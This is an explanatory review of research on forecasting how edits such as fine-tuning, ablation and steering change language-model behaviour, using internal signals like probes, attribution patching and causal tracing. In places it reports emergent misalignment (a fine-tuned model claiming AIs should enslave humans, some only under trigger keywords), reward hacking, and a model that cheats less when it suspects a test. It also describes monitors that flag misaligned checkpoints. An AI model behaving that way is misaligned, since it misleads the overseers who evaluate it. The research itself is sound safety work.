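# Predicting the behavioral effects of model edits from internal signals

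## What does it mean to predict an edit's effect from inside a model?

A large language model generates text using billions of numerical weights set during training. Developers often change the model afterward by training it further on new examples, removing parts of it, or altering its internal state while it runs. Each of these is a *model edit*, a deliberate change to the model's weights or to its activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers mostly learn what an edit did through *behavioral evaluation*, in which they sample answers from the edited model and grade them by hand or with a second model. In a growing body of work, much of it from 2026, researchers examine whether measurements taken inside the model could predict the results of that evaluation with less effort.

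The most obvious reason to predict an edit's effect from internal signals is to reduce the work of testing it. A training run produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and each one needs its own round of sampling and grading. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used about 128,000 generated answers per model to map the side effects of a single editing method.

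Small samples also miss rare behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model can likewise look safe in a beta test but fail once it handles billions of queries. Using a more efficient sampling method, Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An internal signal therefore has to outperform efficient sampling as well as brute-force sampling.

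Some models act differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding one line about a benchmark cut a model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

### From tokens to text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, or blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now standard way to picture this: every token position has a *residual stream*, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*,

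$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_L)$$

The logits are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. The program then uses these probabilities to draw a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

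For a fixed prompt and fixed weights, a model computes the same activations and logits every time, and randomness enters only in sampling each token. One forward pass is enough to compute these internal signals. Measuring behavior directly takes about 300 passes for a 300-token answer, many repetitions if the behavior is uncommon, and then a grader. Most of the hoped-for savings from predicting behavior with internal signals come from this difference.

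### The edits

*Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so there is far less to train and store. *Ablation* removes or neutralizes part of a model's computation by setting a component's output to zero or to its average, or by deleting one direction from the residual stream. A *targeted weight edit* rewrites a few chosen weights to change one thing, such as the city the model gives as a landmark's location.

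*Steering* leaves the weights untouched and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Ong and colleagues write it as

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\bar n_\ell\,v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\bar n_\ell$ adjusts for the fact that activations are larger in some layers than in others. If the developer stops adding the vector, the original model is back.

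Any of these can have *side effects*, meaning changes in behavior that nobody intended. The side effect discussed most in the safety literature is *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. They then sampled answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, had GPT-4o score each answer for harm, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, asserting for instance that AIs should enslave humans, while the unedited model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when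 the user had asked for it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that other groups have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice and with reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a training task scores its answers). Some of their models are misaligned only when particular keywords or contexts appear in the prompt.

### The signals

The simplest internal signal is *drift*, the difference between a model's average activations at some layer before and after the edit, measured on the same fixed prompts. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures drift over 50 neutral prompts in 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained toward a different trait. Roughly half the length of each drift vector lay along a single axis shared by all 24 models. A large drift is therefore weak evidence by itself of any specific change, because much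 of it comes from fine-tuning in general.

To get something more specific out of drift, one needs a direction that stands for a behavior. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Collect activations from prompts that express the behavior and from prompts that express its opposite, average each group, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

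Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built seven such directions, for traits like harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts in favor of it and five against, and paired each prompt with 30 questions, giving 150 activations per side. The dot product of a model's drift with $d$ then measures how far the edit has moved the model along that trait. $d$ can also serve as a steering vector.

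A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that someone trains on activations with known labels. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from the labeled examples and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probes can pick up behavior that has not happened yet. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), linear probes on a partly finished answer estimated how likely a given behavior was to appear in the final output, and did much better than guessing the average. That is still a prediction about the model as it stands. A prediction about an edit takes a further step, namely some estimate of how the edit will move $h$.

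The *logit lens* needs no training at all. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these scores pseudo-logits. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, where it worked reasonably well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo models and struggles with several others, and proposes a learned correction for each layer.

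Lastly, a *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the text on which they are strongest. They can then compare two checkpoints by checking which features grew or shrank. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Galichin and colleagues that suggests this comparison is sensible, because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has.

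In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues are cautious about all such comparisons. A similarity measure can locate the layers where two checkpoints diverge without showing that the divergence matters for behavior, and a list of changed features does not show that the changes are specific to this edit rather than the result of any further training. All of these signals also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed commercial model normally lack.

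### Forecasts, checkpoint readings and simulated edits

Researchers use the word "predict" for three rather different activities, and only some of them do away with sampling.

A *forecast* is made before the edit. For a given concept, Billa's method, for example, applies the logit lens at every layer of the unedited model and counts how often the top-scoring token is the right answer. High accuracy at a layer predicts that steering will work there. Making the forecast doesn't require generating any text. Checking it doesn't either, because Billa measures success as the rise in the probability of one target token. This restricts the method to questions with one-token answers.

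Forecasts about open-ended behavior still depend partly on running the edited model. Ong and colleagues predict side effects from runs of the unsteered model only, but they start from steering vectors that they have already validated by steering with them and grading the output for the targeted behavior. Their forecast removes the need to grade the output for all the other behaviors.

A *checkpoint reading* is taken after the edit, by measuring the model's activations on fixed prompts without generating any text. At each checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations at the last input token, and compute the drift along their seven trait directions. A regression then converts the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. Although the readings themselves need no sampling, they fitted the regression on 624 earlier checkpoints whose misalignment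 rates they had measured by sampling answers and having GPT-4o grade them. A developer who trains many similar models can reuse the regression for all of them, but someone with a single model to check would save little work.

In a *simulated edit*, researchers imitate the edit on the original model and then examine what the model writes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use this approach to predict the effects of fine-tuning on a dataset. They pass the training examples through the original model, average the activations at the final token, and add a scaled copy of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. They then sample ten answers to each question and grade them. This counts as a prediction because it happens before training, and it takes about a fifth of the GPU time that fine-tuning does. However, it still requires sampling and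 grading answers, which is likely to miss rare behavior.

### Scoring fixed responses

There is a measurement that fits neither side neatly. Rather than let the model write, one hands it a response $y$ that somebody else has written and calculates how probable the model finds it, token by token, given the prompt $x$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Computing the log-probability a model assigns to a given response requires no sampling and no judge, and a single forward pass scores the whole response. Because log-probability describes the model's output rather than its intermediate activations, it is closer to a behavioral evaluation than a probe is. When responses differ in length, evaluators usually divide by length, since longer texts are less probable simply because they contain more tokens.

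Betley and colleagues used this approach alongside ordinary sampling. Every ten training steps, they measured the log-probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct assigned to misaligned choices. This log-probability changed similarly at first in models trained on secure and insecure code, then diverged after about 40 steps.

How well such scores substitute for generated answers depends on the set-up. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, rewrote benchmarks for mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and reading so that models only had to score given answers, which cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average. On the trivia benchmark, performance at choosing between a right answer and plausible wrong ones closely tracked generation performance during training, with an average correlation of 0.87. Scoring the right answer alone gave a correlation of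 −0.58, so the score tended to fall as the models improved. A score for one answer leaves out how probable the wrong answers are. Scoring a single harmful response has a similar problem, because the model may assign that wording a low probability but still readily cause the same harm in other words.

### What there is to predict, and how to score it

The least demanding prediction is whether an edit will have its intended effect, as with Billa's steering vectors. For side effects, Ong and colleagues distinguish the size of a change from its sign (whether a behavior becomes stronger or weaker). A method can predict one well and be useless for the other. Often a ranking of behaviors is enough, because a developer with time to test only ten out of 67 mainly needs to know which ten to test.

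Safety decisions tend to need a threshold. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioral shift as a change in a metric between consecutive checkpoints that exceeds a limit set for the application. In their example, a medical assistant correctly recommends urgent care in 85% of emergencies, then 90% after one edit, then 20% after another. With a limit of ten percentage points, only the second edit counts as a behavioral shift. Nghiem and colleagues apply their threshold to the metric's level instead of its change, and label a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its graded answers are misaligned.

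The usual measure for predicted rankings and sizes is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). It ignores scale, so a method that predicted every effect at half its true size would still score 1. For predicted signs, the measure is the share of correct predictions, which means little without knowing how often always guessing the more common sign would be right.

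A monitor that flags cases above a threshold has two error rates. The *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous cases it misses, and the *false positive rate* is the share of safe cases it flags. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from datasets they had kept out of the calibration. Of these, 217 were dangerous and 251 were safe, so the false negative rate is a fraction of 217 and the false positive rate is a fraction of 251. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. But a developer deciding whether to release a checkpoint must still pick a threshold, and even a monitor with an AUROC of 1 will miss every dangerous model if the threshold is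 too high.

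## Can the effect of removing a component be calculated in advance?

Ablation should be the easiest edit to predict, because the developer knows exactly how it changes the component's output, though not how that change will affect the rest of the network. The developer can set the output to zero (zero ablation), set it to its average (mean ablation), or replace it with the component's output on another prompt (resample ablation).

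The components are usually attention heads and neurons. Each layer of a transformer contains a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Researchers can measure a component's effect by ablating it and running the model again, but this takes a forward pass for every component on every prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running the model that many times is impractical, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

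### The first-order estimate

The estimate requires a number that measures the behavior. Researchers often use a logit difference, the logit of one possible next token minus the logit of another. *Attribution Patching*, the post by Nanda that introduced the method, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as its running example. The right continuation is "Mary", so the score $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

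Write $a$ for a component's activation and $\delta$ for the change that the edit makes to it. The true effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

and for a small change, calculus gives the approximation

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ lists how fast the score changes as each number in $a$ changes. The change $\delta$ is $-a$ for zero ablation and $\bar a - a$ for mean ablation. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, 2 and −1, and the gradient is 0.6 and 0.2. Zeroing the output changes the numbers by −2 and +1, so the estimated effect is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.0.

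Attribution patching applies this formula to every component at once. To estimate the effects of resample ablation:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, for instance one in which Mary gives the bag, and store those activations too.
3. Compute $M$ on the original prompt and do one backward pass. This is the procedure that training uses to find gradients, except that here one keeps the gradients for activations instead of weights.
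4. For each component, subtract the original activation from the contrasting one, multiply by the gradient, and add up the results.

The last step is simple arithmetic, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every component. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated a speed-up of 30,000 times over patching each head at each position separately, but acknowledged that the comparison is a little unfair because a sensible person would search more efficiently. These estimates are forecasts in the strict sense because they are made before the edit.

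Nanda's post mostly patches activations from the original prompt into a run on the contrasting one to test which components are sufficient to restore the right answer. Ablation tests which components are necessary. If either of two heads can supply the name "Mary", restoring one recovers the answer, but removing one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the effect of restoring a component and the effect of removing it don't bound each other. A developer therefore can't forecast an ablation by looking up a published patching result for the same component.

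Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, also applied the formula to the connections between components, and did better than earlier automated methods at finding the parts of a network responsible for a task. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the same approximation to changes in weights, so it can also estimate the effects of targeted weight edits. It uses the estimates only to screen candidates, then tests the best ones exactly.

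### Direct logit attribution

There is an even cheaper calculation, which needs one forward pass and no gradients. The final residual stream is the sum of everything that the components have added to it. Before the model turns that sum into logits, layer normalization divides it by a number $s$ that depends on its overall size. If one holds $s$ fixed, the logits are also a sum, with one term per component. The contribution of a component with output $c$ to the logit of token $t$ is

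$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{W_U[t] \cdot c}{s}$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for that token (a fixed rescaling can be folded into the matrix). This is direct logit attribution. It amounts to the logit lens applied to one component's output instead of the whole residual stream, and researchers project steering vectors through the same matrix.

Direct logit attribution leaves out everything that later layers do in response to the component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the quantity it approximates the direct effect, and the full consequence of an ablation the total effect. The two can differ greatly. For example, a head at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next token, because its output can reach the final position only through the attention heads of later layers. Attribution patching follows the gradient through those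 layers, so it estimates the total effect.

### From logits to answers

Even a perfect estimate of the change in logits isn't enough to predict what the model will write. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by $d$. The probability of the favored token is then $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose also that the ablation from the example above, with an estimated effect of −1.0, is applied on two prompts, one where the model starts out confident and one where it doesn't, and that a later component then restores 0.6 of the lost logit difference.

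| Logit difference before the edit | Probability before | Estimated, after a fall of 1.0 | Actual, with 0.6 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 52% |

The same edit lowers the probability of the most likely answer by seven percentage points on the confident prompt and 24 on the uncertain one. The estimate wrongly predicts that the most likely answer will change on the uncertain prompt. The logit difference there falls only to 0.1, so the answer stays the same. An error of 0.6 logits is enough to change the predicted answer on the uncertain prompt (bottom row) but not on the confident one (top row).

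The first-order estimate accounts for the repair only if the later component responds to even small losses. If that component compensates for 60% of any loss, however small, attribution patching would give −0.4 because the gradient also runs through it, while direct logit attribution would still give −1.0. If the component compensates only after the loss passes some threshold, the gradient at the unedited activation doesn't reflect that compensation, and both methods would give −1.0.

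### Saturation

A gradient gives the slope at the starting point, but the slope can change as the component is removed. For example, at a logit difference of 3.0, the slope of the probability curve predicts that a fall of 1.0 will lower the probability by 4.5 percentage points. The actual drop is 7.2 points, because the curve is nearly flat where the model is confident and gets steeper as confidence drops. This is a reason to use logit differences as the score instead of probabilities.

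The same thing happens inside the model, where choosing a different score doesn't help. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, and when only one token's attention score changes, its weight follows the same S-shaped curve. Suppose an edit lowers that attention score from 6, where the weight is 0.998, to −1. The weight falls by 0.73, but the slope at 6 predicts a fall of 0.017, which is about 40 times too small. The estimate will therefore list an important component as irrelevant.

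Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, an open model, particularly among the vectors that determine attention weights. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for what comes after. This adds less than two forward passes of computation.

They also found that the approximation can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is +1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.95, for a true total of 0.05. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by only 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To catch these cases, they compute the gradient repeatedly, cutting out a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

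The method with both fixes is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative that Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* usually improved on it. They judged the methods by how well they shortlist components for exact ablation, which is a lower standard than forecasting the size of an effect. Wrongly shortlisting a component adds one forward pass, whereas an important component left off the list is never tested.

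### Layer normalization

Removing a component also changes the divisor $s$, and with it the contribution of every other component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the result of ablating a head in the last layer as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $s'$ is the divisor after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $s/s' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A tiny change in scale has made up well over a third of the loss.

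The normalization divisor usually shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most, it shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation. Normalization alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers of several models, though Rushing and Nanda offer this figure only as a rough indication.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the error in these estimates comes from normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models until the models could work with a constant divisor, with little loss in performance. In the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution missed the true direct effect of attention heads by 49% of its average size. In the version without normalization, the error was zero, as follows from the algebra. Attribution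 patching did not improve, however. Nanda had blamed normalization for much of its trouble with the residual stream, but on 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, the errors there were about the same with and without normalization, so the other nonlinear parts of the network must be responsible.

### Later components that compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer of a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family did less damage than the layer's direct effect alone would predict, for most layers and prompts, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. They ablated the layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and recorded how each later layer's contribution to the answer changed. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and certain late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading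 answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, and the more general term is self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda then studied single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens and several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers but very uneven. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the original effect on another. In the second case, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. The neurons responsible also varied. For one well-studied head, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. A fixed correction, such as reducing every estimate by 70%, might therefore get the average right but would often be wrong about a particular prompt.

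Self-repair may not have the purpose its name suggests. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models learn to repair themselves, but changed their minds when they found that part of the effect came from the arithmetic of normalization. Some of the rest is what they call anti-erasure. For example, if an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

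Partial cancellation of this kind is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) first examined seven families of open models without ablating anything. They found that in five of them, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. They then scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and double its normal size, and the amount the next layer cancelled grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often supplied some of it instead.

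Direct logit attribution can mislead because it counts contributions that the next layer cancels. Attribution patching can account for this cancellation when it is proportional to the contribution, because a gradient captures a proportional response. Prediction is harder when a later head changes what it attends to. Nanda describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when another head fails. Their response is so nonlinear that the estimated effect can be large when the true effect is close to zero.

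### How accurate are the estimates now?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, listed whether the first-order approximation is adequate as an open question, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still cites it as one. However, reasonably good measurements now exist. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with exact results for 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. It was between 15% and 22% on the John-and-Mary task for all five models tested, and between 42% and 69% on recalling facts.

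Part of that gap may exist because Zhang and Wang swapped in a random token for the factual prompts, which is a cruder change than exchanging two names. But ablations are often crude changes too, so the higher figures shouldn't be dismissed.

They also worked out where the error comes from. To second order, it is

$$\Delta - \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score, that is, how fast the slope itself changes. In the probability example, adding this term raises the predicted loss from 4.5 points to 6.6, against a true loss of 7.2. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was what mattered, and that it had almost no correlation with the curvature of the component itself. This explains why repairs confined to one spot, such as recomputing the attention weights, leave much of the error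 in place. One extra backward pass gives the correction. Splitting the edit into several smaller steps and correcting each one is more accurate still, as their results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Task | First-order error | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

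The correction works very well on two of the tasks but hardly at all on the one where it is most needed. On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single-step correction even raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for the formula.

If the correction is large relative to the estimate, the estimate may be wrong, and a developer can compute this ratio without making the edit. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had estimates that far off. A developer could use the ratio to choose which components to actually ablate, but it isn't reliable enough to guarantee that the other estimates are accurate.

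Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on any one prompt, the errors for many components tend to be in the same direction. They measured the exact effects of ablating 256 neurons per layer, choosing some to gauge the typical error and the rest because their estimated effects were the largest. They then shifted all the remaining estimates by the typical error. On models of up to 32 billion parameters, the leftover error was about 1% of the summed effects. This is impressive, although single neurons are the easy case because removing one is a small change. When they instead applied corrections for attention heads from earlier prompts to new ones, the error in average effects fell by more than 75% on factual questions but rose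 by 52% on the name task in one model.

A method that estimates effects well in one model may do poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 in one and 0.09 in the other.

All of these figures concern components taken one at a time. Nanda found that the estimate is decent for small pieces such as head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream, and many edits of practical interest are large. Deleting a direction at every layer or removing a dozen heads together also creates interactions that single-component estimates leave out. Zhang and Wang point out that the number of calculations needed to measure every pairwise interaction grows with the square of the number of components. For an edit that large, there is usually only one candidate to test, and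 running the edited model takes less computation and gives the exact effect.

### From one token to a whole answer

The accuracy figures above are for single predictions, mostly of the next token in a language model, but behavioral evaluations grade whole answers. Zhang and colleagues say that open-ended language behavior still has to be tested, and judging by the arithmetic, it will probably be much harder to predict.

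Suppose an ablation moves 1% of the probability at each position from one token to another. Over a 300-token answer, the chance that at least one token comes out differently is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. From that token on, the model is continuing a different text with different activations, so a gradient computed on the old text no longer applies. Many of these changes will be harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another. A few, such as opening with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", determine the rest of the answer. The first-order estimate can give the shift in probability at that opening token, but it can't predict how a grader would score the text that follows.

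Scoring a fixed response avoids the branching. The response's log-probability is a smooth function of the activations, so attribution patching can estimate how an ablation would change it over all 300 tokens at once. Like any score for a single wording, this estimate does not cover other ways the model could word the same response.

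## Does finding a behavior inside a model show how to change it?

The previous section covered ways to estimate the effects of a given edit. Much interpretability research starts instead from a behavior. Researchers look for the place or direction in a model that carries information about the behavior, which they call localization, and then expect an edit there to change the behavior. If that expectation were reliable, a developer could choose an edit and predict its success by examining only the unedited model.

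### Tracing facts and editing them

Some of the clearest tests involve factual knowledge. The usual way to localize a fact is causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and store its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
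2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy a stored activation back in at one layer and token position, and see how far the probability recovers.

The recovery is the tracing effect,

$$\text{TE}_{t,\ell} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, h_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

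where $o$ is the right answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ the noisy subject, $r$ the rest of the prompt, and $h_{t,\ell}$ the restored activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. In practice, researchers restore a few neighboring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five MLP layers at a time.

Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, which edits one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. The tracing effects, averaged over many facts, were largest in the early layers, so they chose to edit layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

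Hase and colleagues checked whether the link between tracing effects and edit success also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at nine layers. They measured edit success as the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

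These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the variance that layer choice explains probably comes from the poor result at the last layer. But the conclusion held when Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task that copies the tracing set-up, in which the edit has to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject.

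Their explanation is that many layers could hold a fact, even though only some of them do. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Rome" would outweigh them, even if tracing finds nothing at layer 6. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

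*Does Localization Inform Editing?* covers only short English prompts and two fairly old models, but more recent work has had similar results. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) studies unlearning, or making a model forget something it was trained on. In a controlled experiment, the researchers injected knowledge into a model and located it accurately, but its location didn't predict which intervention would work better. They conclude that localization is somewhat informative but isn't enough to decide which parameters to edit. Locating a fact before editing it is still one of the mainstream approaches, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026).

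### Random locations can work as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit at a located site can be misleading evidence that the site was the right one. Wang and Veitch started with an established method for making a model more truthful. It trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a difference-of-means vector to each. They compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen by probes worked far better than editing the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

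But this comparison is flawed because the choice of heads and the steering vectors both come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a noisy vector. To separate the choice of heads from the quality of the vectors, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They fine-tuned the model to prefer truthful answers, using a low-rank correction that could act only through the selected heads. This worked about as well at the 16 heads chosen by probes as at all the heads, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each matched the all-heads result, none of which had an accurate probe.

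The outcome therefore depends on the type of edit. Probe accuracy predicted where a simple steering vector would work, but not where an optimized edit would. The heads chosen by probes still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which score fixed answers instead of generated ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for the model's knowledge than for the text it generates, though they don't consider this firm evidence. Given the difference in results, a forecast that holds for fixed answers may not hold for generated text.

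The effects of ablation should be easier to predict from a location than those of fine-tuning, because ablation can only remove what a component already contributes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that particular capabilities depend on particular attention heads, and that ablating those heads removes the capability. However, the method finds the heads by damaging the model and measuring the loss in performance, so it has already measured what ablation does, which a probe or a tracing effect would have to predict.

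### The most readable direction may steer poorly

The same problem arises with directions found by probes. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied models that call external tools more often than they need to. They had each model begin every step with a heading, such as one for reasoning or one for running code. On Llama-3.1-70B, they compared several directions for distinguishing these two headings using the activations at layer 45. They scaled the directions to the same length and used each one to steer the model away from running code on 200 held-out math problems.

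| Direction | AUROC for telling the headings apart | Average tool calls with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference of means, rescaled for variance | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

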